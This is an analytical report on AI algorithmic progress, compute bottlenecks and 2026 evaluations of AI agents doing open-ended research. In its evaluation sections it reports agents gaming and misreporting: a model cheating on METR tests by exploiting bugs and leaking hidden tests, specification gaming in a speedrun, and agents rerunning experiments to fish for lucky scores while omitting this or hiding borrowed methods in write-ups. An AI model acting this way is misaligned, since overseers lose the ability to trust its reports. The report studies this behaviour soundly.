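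They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million weights, and found that the transformer gains more from extra compute. In their fitted curves, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks with training compute *F* in proportion to *F*<sup>−0.093</sup> for the transformer and *F*<sup>−0.067</sup> for the LSTM. For the LSTM to match the transformer, its compute has to grow as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's by 10<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 2.4. The measured gain from this single 2017 invention thus keeps growing as long as training runs do.

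Gundlach and Fogelson's team extended these curves to the typical compute of notable models in 2023. Since the gains multiply, the fairest way to divide the credit is to count the doublings each change contributed.

| Change | Compute saved | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better split of compute between network size and data | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
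| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

The second row shows the gain from the Chinchilla scaling law, which in 2022 corrected standard advice that had led developers to build networks too large for the amount of data they learned from. This gain also grows with scale. In a small training run of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the whole decade of research reduces the computation needed by only about 20-fold, while better chips gave about a 32-fold gain over ten years.

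The total of 3,360 depends on a long extrapolation, from LSTM runs that used less than 10<sup>17</sup> operations to runs about 100,000 times larger than the largest of them. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, although the first two rows still accounted for most of it. The 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain, which is 6.5 times the central figure. Better data or many small unmeasured improvements could account for the gap.

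The third row may also be too small. It includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that put this factor at 7 and 20 in large runs. In both papers, the factor grows with scale.

If the basic finding holds, the steady trend reflects steady growth in compute more than a steady supply of new ideas. Gundlach and Fogelson's team illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

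### Waiting for rare ideas

A sceptic can take this as support for the stall argument. If a few ideas produced most of the progress, overcoming a limit may require another idea of that kind, and trend lines can't predict when someone will find it.

A defender can answer that such ideas have kept coming, with the transformer in 2017, the Chinchilla correction in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. Ho's article puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly a factor of 10 on some science and mathematics benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says they were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some tests.

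Three such ideas in ten years allow only a rough estimate. If ideas of this size arrive at random at that rate, the chance that none arrives in the two years to the end of 2028 is *e*<sup>−0.6</sup>, or about 55%. An idea that did arrive might be unrelated to the limit in question. But the rate may have risen, because far more people work on AI now than in 2017, and they have agents to help them. The record supports confidence that big ideas will keep coming over a decade or so, but it is weak evidence that a particular limit will be gone within two years.

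*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason why the big gains depended on scale. Companies kept expanding their compute, so researchers looked for methods that worked well in large runs. If compute had been fixed, they might have found methods that made better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already try to do. In that case, the past dependence on scale would reflect which methods researchers looked for, and would not show that large gains were unavailable at small scale.

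### A jump and then a faster trend

Reasoning models are also a test of whether a new idea gives a single boost or changes the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, using data up to some date, and checked how well each curve predicted the following months. On three of the measures (Epoch's capability index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to the reasoning models and another to the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

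Ho and colleagues had found something similar with older data. In their analysis, the capability of the best models grew by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterward. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, and because the change came several months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model.

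Later scores make it less likely that reasoning models brought only a one-time gain. On the published index, the two slopes are roughly 8 and 16 points a year, if the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the index's reference point. According to Epoch's list of work on software progress, GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so the record rose by about 15 points a year. After a one-time gain, growth should have fallen back towards 8.

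The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this benchmark, a model has five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. That is closer to AI research than a mathematics contest is, so the result counts somewhat against the defender's view. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with confidence.

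The faster trend also reflects more than better algorithms, since companies used more compute for reinforcement learning and for running their models over the same months. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming, so they show faster progress on tasks with checkable answers but not necessarily in research judgement.

### More researchers, the same chips

If AI systems took over research, a company could vastly increase its research labour within months, but not its supply of chips. How much faster its algorithms would then improve depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, which need chips.

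One reason to expect a bottleneck is that algorithmic progress depends on scale. Forethought's notes use an earlier version of Gundlach and Fogelson's figures to compare efficiency growth with and without growing compute. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the historical path, but would have doubled only about every 13 months with training runs held at 10<sup>18</sup> operations. The transformer accounted for most of that slower progress. Forethought adds that this dependence on scale could help or hinder future progress, since very large training runs may make useful methods available that nobody could have noticed in smaller ones.

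The same problem affects the estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, which determine whether automated research would accelerate or fade. Those estimates assume that algorithms improve about 3-fold a year and attribute the whole gain to research. *r* should be higher if the true rate is nearer 10-fold, but lower if much of the gain came from larger training runs. Ho doesn't know which correction is bigger but now thinks runaway progress is less likely than before.

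Experiments are the more familiar bottleneck. Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can stand in for another, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) W^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here *Y* is the pace of algorithmic progress, *K* is compute for research, and *W* is the research labour that people and AI systems supply. All three are set to 1 at today's levels. Forethought sets the weight *α* to a half in its calculation. The important number is *ρ*, which measures how easily labour replaces compute. When *ρ* is below zero, progress requires both inputs.

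If *ρ* is −0.2 and research labour grows without limit while compute stays at 1, the term *W*<sup>−0.2</sup> approaches zero and *Y* approaches 0.5<sup>1/−0.2</sup> = 0.5<sup>−5</sup> = 32. Progress could then never be more than about 30 times as fast as today, no matter how many researchers there were or how clever they were. Other values of *ρ* give very different limits.

| *ρ* | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
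|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

With ten times the labour, most rows have similar values, so the value of *ρ* matters little early in automation but a great deal later.

Estimates from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI has used −0.4, a figure for American manufacturing. Forethought thinks these numbers exaggerate the bottleneck, because they come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of 2, while the formula is applied to millionfold or larger changes. The estimates also describe what happens when a factory gets more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. And an AI company can use more efficient training methods to run more experiments on the same chips.

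The natural objection is that only experiments close to full size count, and the compute these need doesn't fall, because the best models keep growing. Forethought replies that for ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of chips. The number of possible near-full-size experiments has therefore fallen, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is the best argument on Forethought's side, but scale-dependent gains weaken it. If bigger runs produced much of the measured progress, the trend could have continued while the supply of ideas shrank. Forethought guesses that *ρ* lies between −0.2 and 0.

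Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how easily AI companies can substitute compute for labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace people with chips should buy more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. They measured this response with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). Their estimate was 2.58, and any value above 1 means that labour and compute can replace each other well enough for there to be no ceiling.

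Then they changed one assumption, so that research needed near-full-size experiments instead of just compute, and the estimate dropped to −0.10. Negative values are impossible under the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had just 27 observations, one for each company and year. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed, but testing the second version requires data on that number.

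### When more researchers get in each other's way

Even with enough chips, only so many researchers can work on a problem at once. Trammell (2026) contrasts research with manufacturing in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. More researchers help only if they can divide up the work and combine the results.

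Some research steps also have to wait for others. A training run is a sequence of computations, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run much shorter. Agents have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating one another's plans. AI systems should be better at this than people in some ways, because a new copy can start with everything its predecessors have written down. But copies of one model think alike, as Lambert also argued. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

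Progress after automation then depends on how quickly the tools for coordinating agents improve. If they improve as fast as the number of agents grows, the usual forecasts of accelerating progress hold. If they improve more slowly, the acceleration takes longer. If they improve just enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the rate of progress once, and it stays at that level. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large teams of agents the same well-defined task, such as making a small GPT model train faster, for the same length of time to find the team size at which extra agents stop helping.

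As with Amdahl's law, these limits cap how much automation can speed up research, but a cap of 6 or 30 times today's pace would not stall progress.

### Telling a shortage of chips from a stall

If capability growth slowed, the formula from Ho and colleagues could help show whether the cause was algorithms or compute. The training compute of the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With *k* at 0.168, that growth adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units of capability a year. Better algorithms add 0.297. The sum is close to the 0.55 units a year by which the best models improved.

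If algorithms stopped improving completely while compute kept growing 5-fold a year, capability would still rise by 0.27 units a year, about half the old rate. The threshold set earlier for a stall is a quarter of the old rate, so this would count as a slower rise. If compute also doubled only half as often, capability would rise by about 0.135 units a year, right at the threshold. The estimate of *k* is shaky, but if compute keeps growing 5-fold a year, the values for the three Llama families give between 35% and 59% of the old rate, so all three imply a slower rise rather than a stall.

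To predict a clear stall, a sceptic has to argue both that new ideas will run out and that extra compute will add less capability than before, which means a fall in *k*. *k* could fall if the best models had mastered everything on the tests except the tasks that the limit blocks.

A shortage of chips and an algorithmic stall should leave different traces:

| What to look at | Shortage of compute | Algorithmic stall |
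|---|---|---|
| Compute behind the largest training runs | Grows more slowly | Keeps growing |
| Compute needed for a fixed score | Keeps falling | Falls little or not at all |
| A company that suddenly gets far more chips | Pulls ahead | Gains little |
| Larger models with the same recipe | Make fewer of the errors in question | Make those errors about as often |

A shortage of chips for experiments could be mistaken for a limit in the algorithms. If a company put most of its chips into one giant training run and into serving customers, its largest runs would keep growing while its algorithms stopped improving. Gundlach and Fogelson's team add that the best ideas may be the hardest to spot under such conditions, because a method that helps at large scale can look unremarkable in a small trial. Only the companies could check for a shortage directly, by giving researchers more chips and seeing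 whether improvements resume. Outsiders would have to rely on reports of how many promising ideas are waiting to be tested.

### Efficiency at known tasks and missing abilities

These rates all measure how quickly the resources needed to reach a level of performance fall once some model has reached it. Steady progress on them therefore doesn't show that today's algorithms can reach levels no model has reached, and measuring the rates more accurately wouldn't change that.

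If every model scored zero on a test of research judgement, whatever its size, a 10-fold efficiency gain in a year would reduce the compute a developer needs, but the score would stay at zero. Efficiency measured on every other test would still show the same trend. Gundlach and Fogelson's team encounter the same problem when they define their measure. If a method levels off below some performance, the compute it needs to reach that performance is effectively infinite, so no ratio exists to compare it with a method that succeeds.

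Measures of efficiency barely capture some of the most important recent changes. Byrnes lists training on human preferences, reasoning at length before answering, handling images, and using tools. Long reasoning did count as an efficiency gain on some benchmarks, but more importantly, it removed the limit on logical reasoning.

That success is better evidence for the defender than any doubling time, because people built a system with an ability that earlier systems lacked. But it is one case, and programs could check the answers that the models trained on. Someone who expects research judgement to follow has to argue from a few such examples and whatever agents can already do on research problems that are new to them.

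## Testing AI agents on research they have not seen

In 2026 several groups gave AI agents research problems whose answers the agents were unlikely to have read. The agents did well when a program scored each attempt, but badly when they had to work out for themselves what would count as progress. Either result can overstate or understate the agents' research judgement, depending on how the test was designed.

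### How a research test can mislead

An agent can sometimes raise an automatic score without doing the work. METR (2026) encountered this when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or breaks the task's rules. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness. Some of Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. The final measurement depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat.

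Testers can compare an agent with the researchers who answered a question if the answer is already published, but that answer may be in the model's training data. ResearchGym, a benchmark, reduces this risk by using conference papers from 2025. It gives the agent each paper's datasets, scoring programs and older baseline methods, but withholds the new method. This protection weakens as newer models train on more recent text, and unpublished papers are safer only until they are released.

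The obvious ways to grade open-ended research have faults. Peer review, for example, is inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. This inconsistency favours anyone who submits many papers. If each paper from an AI system has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>), and can announce it without mentioning the rejections.

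AI reviewers cost less, but *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the one it used, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, can't be trusted on its own. A reviewer who sees only the finished paper also misses faults in the work behind it. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that a December 2026 study of 135 AI-written papers found integrity defects in 114, and that none of the 135 met all the criteria scientists had set. An expert who has worked on the same question can judge a paper much better, but will usually know that an AI wrote it.

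An agent's score also depends on its budget and its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. A capable model can fail because its tools keep crashing. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note how hard it is to attribute an agent's performance to one component, and they want evaluators to read the whole run as well as the result. Time limits can also affect whether people or agents do better. RE-Bench, an early test on machine-learning engineering problems, compared people with agents built on models such as o1-preview. METR found that agents submitted new solutions over ten times as fast as people. Most of these solutions brought no improvement, but occasionally one was very good. People gained more from extra time, and with eight hours they beat the best agents.

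### Two unpublished papers, six days each

Kirgis and colleagues wanted open questions, answers that no model could have read, and graders who knew the subject in depth. They worked with researchers who had written two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. An agent received the central question of one paper, with no hints about promising approaches, and had to write a paper of its own. One of the original authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

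For one question, the agent had to find out whether language models' personality traits, such as a tendency to be verbose, can be measured and adjusted separately by changing a model's weights. The other question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. TabPFN gives no warning when new data differ so much from its examples that its predictions become unreliable. The agent had to build an alarm that goes off when a change in the data harms the predictions, but not otherwise, and that uses something particular to this type of model.

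Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, a harness that works with different companies' models. They had six days, including a one-day extension. They also had $3,000 in model credits, further credits for chips, a Linux machine and open web access. They could start helper agents, check their remaining budgets at any time and send drafts to several AI reviewers.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. A person had to fix only one error, a bug in OpenClaw.

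The authors nevertheless rejected both papers. The paper on personality traits scored 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the TabPFN paper scored 1. The collaborators had estimated a 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better.

The TabPFN paper shows what went wrong. The agent tried several alarm signals based on the model's internal workings, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, called this a fallacy of proof by example. The agent then fell back on an alarm that used only the model's predictions. This alarm beat two published methods on data the agent had altered artificially. On real changes in data, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

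Some of the work was useful. The literature reviews impressed both graders, and each paper contained a minor finding that interested them. The agents also started with hypotheses similar to the human authors'.

### Good first ideas, dropped too soon

That last detail is surprising, because many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected ideas to be the hard part. These agents had reasonable ideas but started having trouble when one seemed to fail.

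The agent studying personality traits planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. After the first method gave some basic positive results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and never changed its approach again, although about 110 hours remained. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas first and rejected them on little evidence, so they ended up with their weakest ones. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the personality paper, said the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

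A short calculation shows how easily a small experiment can kill a good idea. Suppose a new method improves a score by *d* points, repeated runs of either method vary with a standard deviation of *s* points, and the agent runs each method *n* times. The chance that the new method comes out no better than the old one is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a real gain of 2 points, a standard deviation of 3 and a single run of each method, the chance is 32%. With 16 runs of each it falls to 3%. An agent that has 110 hours left can afford the extra runs.

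Criticism did not put the agents back on course either. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews contained many of the objections that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until the paper was honest but had little substance. The AI reviews listed the most damaging objection, that the agents had relied on hand-picked or artificial data, among many minor ones, and the agents gave it about the same weight. They gave too much weight to the Stanford reviewer, the most lenient of the tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

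They also stopped with resources to spare. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the draft again. Both papers exceeded the page limit the agents had been given, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

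Kirgis and colleagues attribute these failures to a lack of judgement and creative problem-solving, though some of the collaborators see faulty reasoning or an inability to abandon an early conclusion.

### How much two rejections prove

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It did find a dataset with a real change in it, while the first agent had mostly worked without one. It made the opposite mistake with money, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It used most of the money to try out hypotheses, leaving little to test the best one at scale or write it up.

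A bug in OpenClaw forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the other agent five times, and the agents lost some of their context each time. The bug probably wasn't the main cause of their failures, since both agents failed in similar ways.

The grading is easier to criticise, because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and each had spent months working on a different answer to the same question. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and the interpretation. They published the reviews, and the logs where they could, so that others can check. The rules may have encouraged one of the failures, because the agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

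Two verdicts are too few to show much on their own. If agents could write an acceptable paper half the time, they would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. At a conference that accepts a quarter of submissions, two ordinary human papers would both be rejected 56% of the time. Also, no humans were tested under the same conditions. The original researchers had months and used far more computing time, and most people would probably fail to produce a NeurIPS paper in six days.

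The logs are better evidence because the agents repeated many of the same mistakes in every run. A good researcher with six days might also fail, but probably wouldn't give up on every approach in the first 14 hours.

Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much frontier AI development depends on work like this. If most of that development is improving well-defined scores, agents could speed it up a great deal without being able to write a good paper. This is the same question as in premise 2, whether AI research needs the ability that the limit blocks.

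### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval also gives agents an open-ended search, but it scores the result numerically. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first round. The agents had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method from human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO was hidden from the agents. Two models whose training data did not include the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

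On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 got 2%, effectively no improvement.

The agents' own reports made their results look better than this. When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If a useless method scores 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the best of ten runs will score about 61.5 on average, so the method will appear to work. Both models recognised in their reasoning that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). The Fable 5 write-up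 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented borrowed or ineffective mechanisms as new.

Kirgis and colleagues had looked for this kind of deception and found no significant case. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The task may explain the difference, because an agent with one number to beat has an obvious figure to inflate. Inflated reports also give people more to check.

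By the time Epoch AI published, there were newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, although the agent had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO, got several negative results and gave up. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

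Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as having them. Fable 5.1's attempt suggests how this can be true even though the engineering in the shadow evaluations succeeded. Both Fable 5.1 and the TabPFN agent could run experiments. But Fable 5.1 drew the wrong conclusion from a few discouraging results and abandoned a method that works. The TabPFN agent may have made the same mistake with ideas whose value nobody knows.

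The comparison is harder on the models than it looks, for two reasons. First, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues, so its 2% may not reflect what the underlying model can do. Second, SDPO became a paper because it worked, and the comparison leaves out human projects that tried to beat the same kind of baseline and failed. One attempt per model against one human success is weak evidence of how agents compare with a typical researcher.

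A company could also make many attempts. If one run in a hundred found a method as good as SDPO, the search might cost a few hundred thousand dollars at Epoch AI's scale, which a leading laboratory would gladly pay. The laboratory would then have to repeat the winning runs from scratch, because the best of a hundred noisy scores tends to overstate a method's quality even more than the best of ten.

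### Where tuning ends and invention begins

Agents do much better when people have already decided what to improve and how to measure it. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. METR (2026) values such contests because the task resembles real AI research and past records show how fast people improved on it. Kirgis and colleagues list a large automated search, published by the company Prime Intellect in May 2026, in which agents beat the human baseline.

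Another contest is to train a network on one chip, as quickly as possible, to recognise small pictures with 94% accuracy. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* found that Claude Fable 5 reached the state of the art and exploited loopholes in the rules. Training takes only a few seconds, so an agent can try a change and see the score more than a thousand times an hour. It can make progress through small changes without understanding why they help.

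Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, by Wen and colleagues in April 2026, left more for the agents to work out. Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong model on a weaker model's answers, which are often wrong, and trying to make it outperform the weaker one. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Several agents worked on the problem in parallel over a long period, and Kirgis and colleagues write that, in a limited comparison, the agents improved on what people had achieved. The agents had to come up with training ideas, not just adjust settings. But people had chosen the problem, and a program scored each idea by how well the trained model performed.

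MLS-Bench tests whether agents can find better methods within existing machine-learning systems and scores the results against methods designed by experts. An agent may change only a narrow part of each system, so it cannot raise its score by tuning the rest. This restriction also means that somebody has already found where an improvement is possible.

| Test | What people settle beforehand | What the agent has to supply |
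|---|---|---|
| Training speed records | The target, the hardware and the clock | Faster code or settings |
| MLS-Bench | The system, the score and the part that may change | A better method for that part |
| ResearchGym | The data, the score and the older methods | A method in place of the one withheld |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | The problem and the score | Training ideas, and a choice among them |
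| InnovationEval | The baseline and the score | A new method that beats the baseline |
| Shadow evaluations | The question | Hypotheses, data, experiments and a decision about when the question is answered |

None of the tests in the table measures only tuning or only invention. An agent could set a speed record with a new training method, or get a good score on ResearchGym by carefully tuning an old one. A score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so Epoch AI's researchers had to read the agents' code and reasoning to learn that Sol had copied. *InnoGym*, a benchmark of 18 engineering and science tasks, therefore measures novelty separately from improvement over the best known solution. Some agents found novel approaches, but these weren't robust enough to improve performance much.

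When agents choose their own topics, they mostly produce small variations on existing work. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a 12-week study in which people picked broad themes, many of them in AI research, and 936 agents published 936 studies. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher for experimental rigour and clarity, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of the human papers. Without human direction, the agents kept returning to small open models and slightly altered benchmarks. At least some of the ratings came from language models that read only the text, so the gap in rigour is less certain than the gap in novelty.

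Reports of record-breaking agents are also hard to generalise from because, as METR (2026) warns, people mostly report AI's successes in research. These successes still show what agents can do when they have a good score to optimise, but not how many problems in AI research have such a score.

### Epoch AI's own work

Most research work is less ambitious than a NeurIPS paper, so Epoch AI also tested agents on ordinary tasks from its own office. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics, which they graded by the standards they apply to human work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that the October round tested six models on 11 tasks. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

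Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which may help explain why an agent stops improving a paper that still has serious faults.

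Of the two best-known models, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points above the October leaders. If Epoch AI kept the tasks and the marking the same, one company's models improved a lot between the rounds and the other's didn't improve. Yet the two models are roughly level on Epoch AI's capability index. So, as sceptics have argued, a rising index doesn't guarantee better performance on this kind of work. But a gain of 17 points from one version to the next is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit.

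### An algorithmic limit or a gap in training

Many of the failures look like bad habits that more training could correct. The limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass is firmer than whatever makes an agent stop with half its money unspent or forget a page limit. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn how long work takes from human writing, and so don't account for being able to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's overspending fits this explanation, because an agent with a poor sense of its resources could spend too much or too little. The agents also did better with more reasoning. In pilot runs without the extra reasoning, they skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the graders.

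It is hard to reward the right behaviour when a project takes days and no program can score the result. AI reviewers might provide the score, since those in the shadow evaluations spotted many of the right faults. Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable reviewer could drive fast progress through reinforcement learning. They can't say whether theirs was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The obvious next step is to test such reviewers on both strong and weak papers.

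In another field, AI checkers have quickly become better at finding errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested them on papers that evaluate public policies. The share of errors that the best checker caught rose from around 30% to 99% in eighteen months. A model trained against such a checker would probably learn to avoid errors, but that is only part of research. The agents in the shadow evaluations wrote code that reproduced every result in their papers, but the papers still weren't worth publishing.

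There is also evidence of a problem that is harder to fix. Agents in pilot runs had also stopped exploring too soon, so Kirgis and colleagues explicitly told the agents to explore for longer, but this made little difference. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness, it based broad changes on a single example, much as the agents had done in their research. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a test by other Epoch AI researchers in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times, with notes on what they had learned, and got no better at it. Such models may also learn little from a week of failed experiments.

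The newest models seem to be getting better at doubting what they have been given, which is one part of this. Clark describes a test in which agents measure how heat moves through an unknown material, using a simulator that may leave out some of the physics. When it does, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are reliable at their default settings, while the Claude 5.5 models recover only when they reason the longest. The agents have to notice that the problem is in the simulator, which is closer to interpreting an ambiguous result than to tuning a score. But the answer can still be checked, so companies could train models on many such tasks.

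Together, the results suggest that agents fall short in managing a project and testing an idea, and that training can close this gap. They are much weaker evidence about whether agents can choose a direction worth pursuing, because Kirgis and colleagues supplied the question and Epoch AI supplied the target.

Repeating the tests on newer models would help settle this. The existing results will go out of date quickly. At OpenAI, agents' estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more papers, but stronger models have already appeared.

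Each round will need new questions, since the paper on personality traits is now public and the newest models know about SDPO. It will also need more than two, because a system that writes an acceptable paper one time in five would probably fail on both if given only two. Giving human teams some of the questions and the same six days would show how hard the task is, and mixing their papers with the agents' would make it harder for graders to favour people.

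If the main problem is training, the authors' grades should rise over several rounds, and agents should stick with a promising idea long enough to test it properly. If it is an algorithmic limit, agents would keep getting better at engineering and would spend their budgets sensibly, but graders would still find their papers narrow and cautious. If this continued for two or three years despite serious attempts to train models for research, it would strongly support the stall argument with L as research judgement.

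## Measuring how much AI speeds up the laboratories

An agent that writes a poor paper on its own may still be very useful to a good researcher. For the stall argument, it matters whether AI companies now improve their models faster, and how much of any speedup comes from AI. The companies publish many figures on their staff's use of agents, but most measure activity, and the few that measure progress depend on data that outsiders can't see.

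### Eight times as much code

By the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's shared programs as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because counting lines of code ignores their quality. Even when AI-written changes pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the people who maintain open-source projects would reject about half of them, according to METR's *Notes*.

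Good code is also only one part of research. In a July 2026 note titled *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much more research the extra code implies. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI speeds up nothing else they do. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of other work. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

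That model assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate degree. If code is of little use without more thinking and planning, we might expect a much smaller gain. Kwa checked this with a more general model:

$$U = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\, g^{\,\sigma-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)} \qquad M = \frac{g^{\,\sigma}}{U^{\,\sigma-1}}$$

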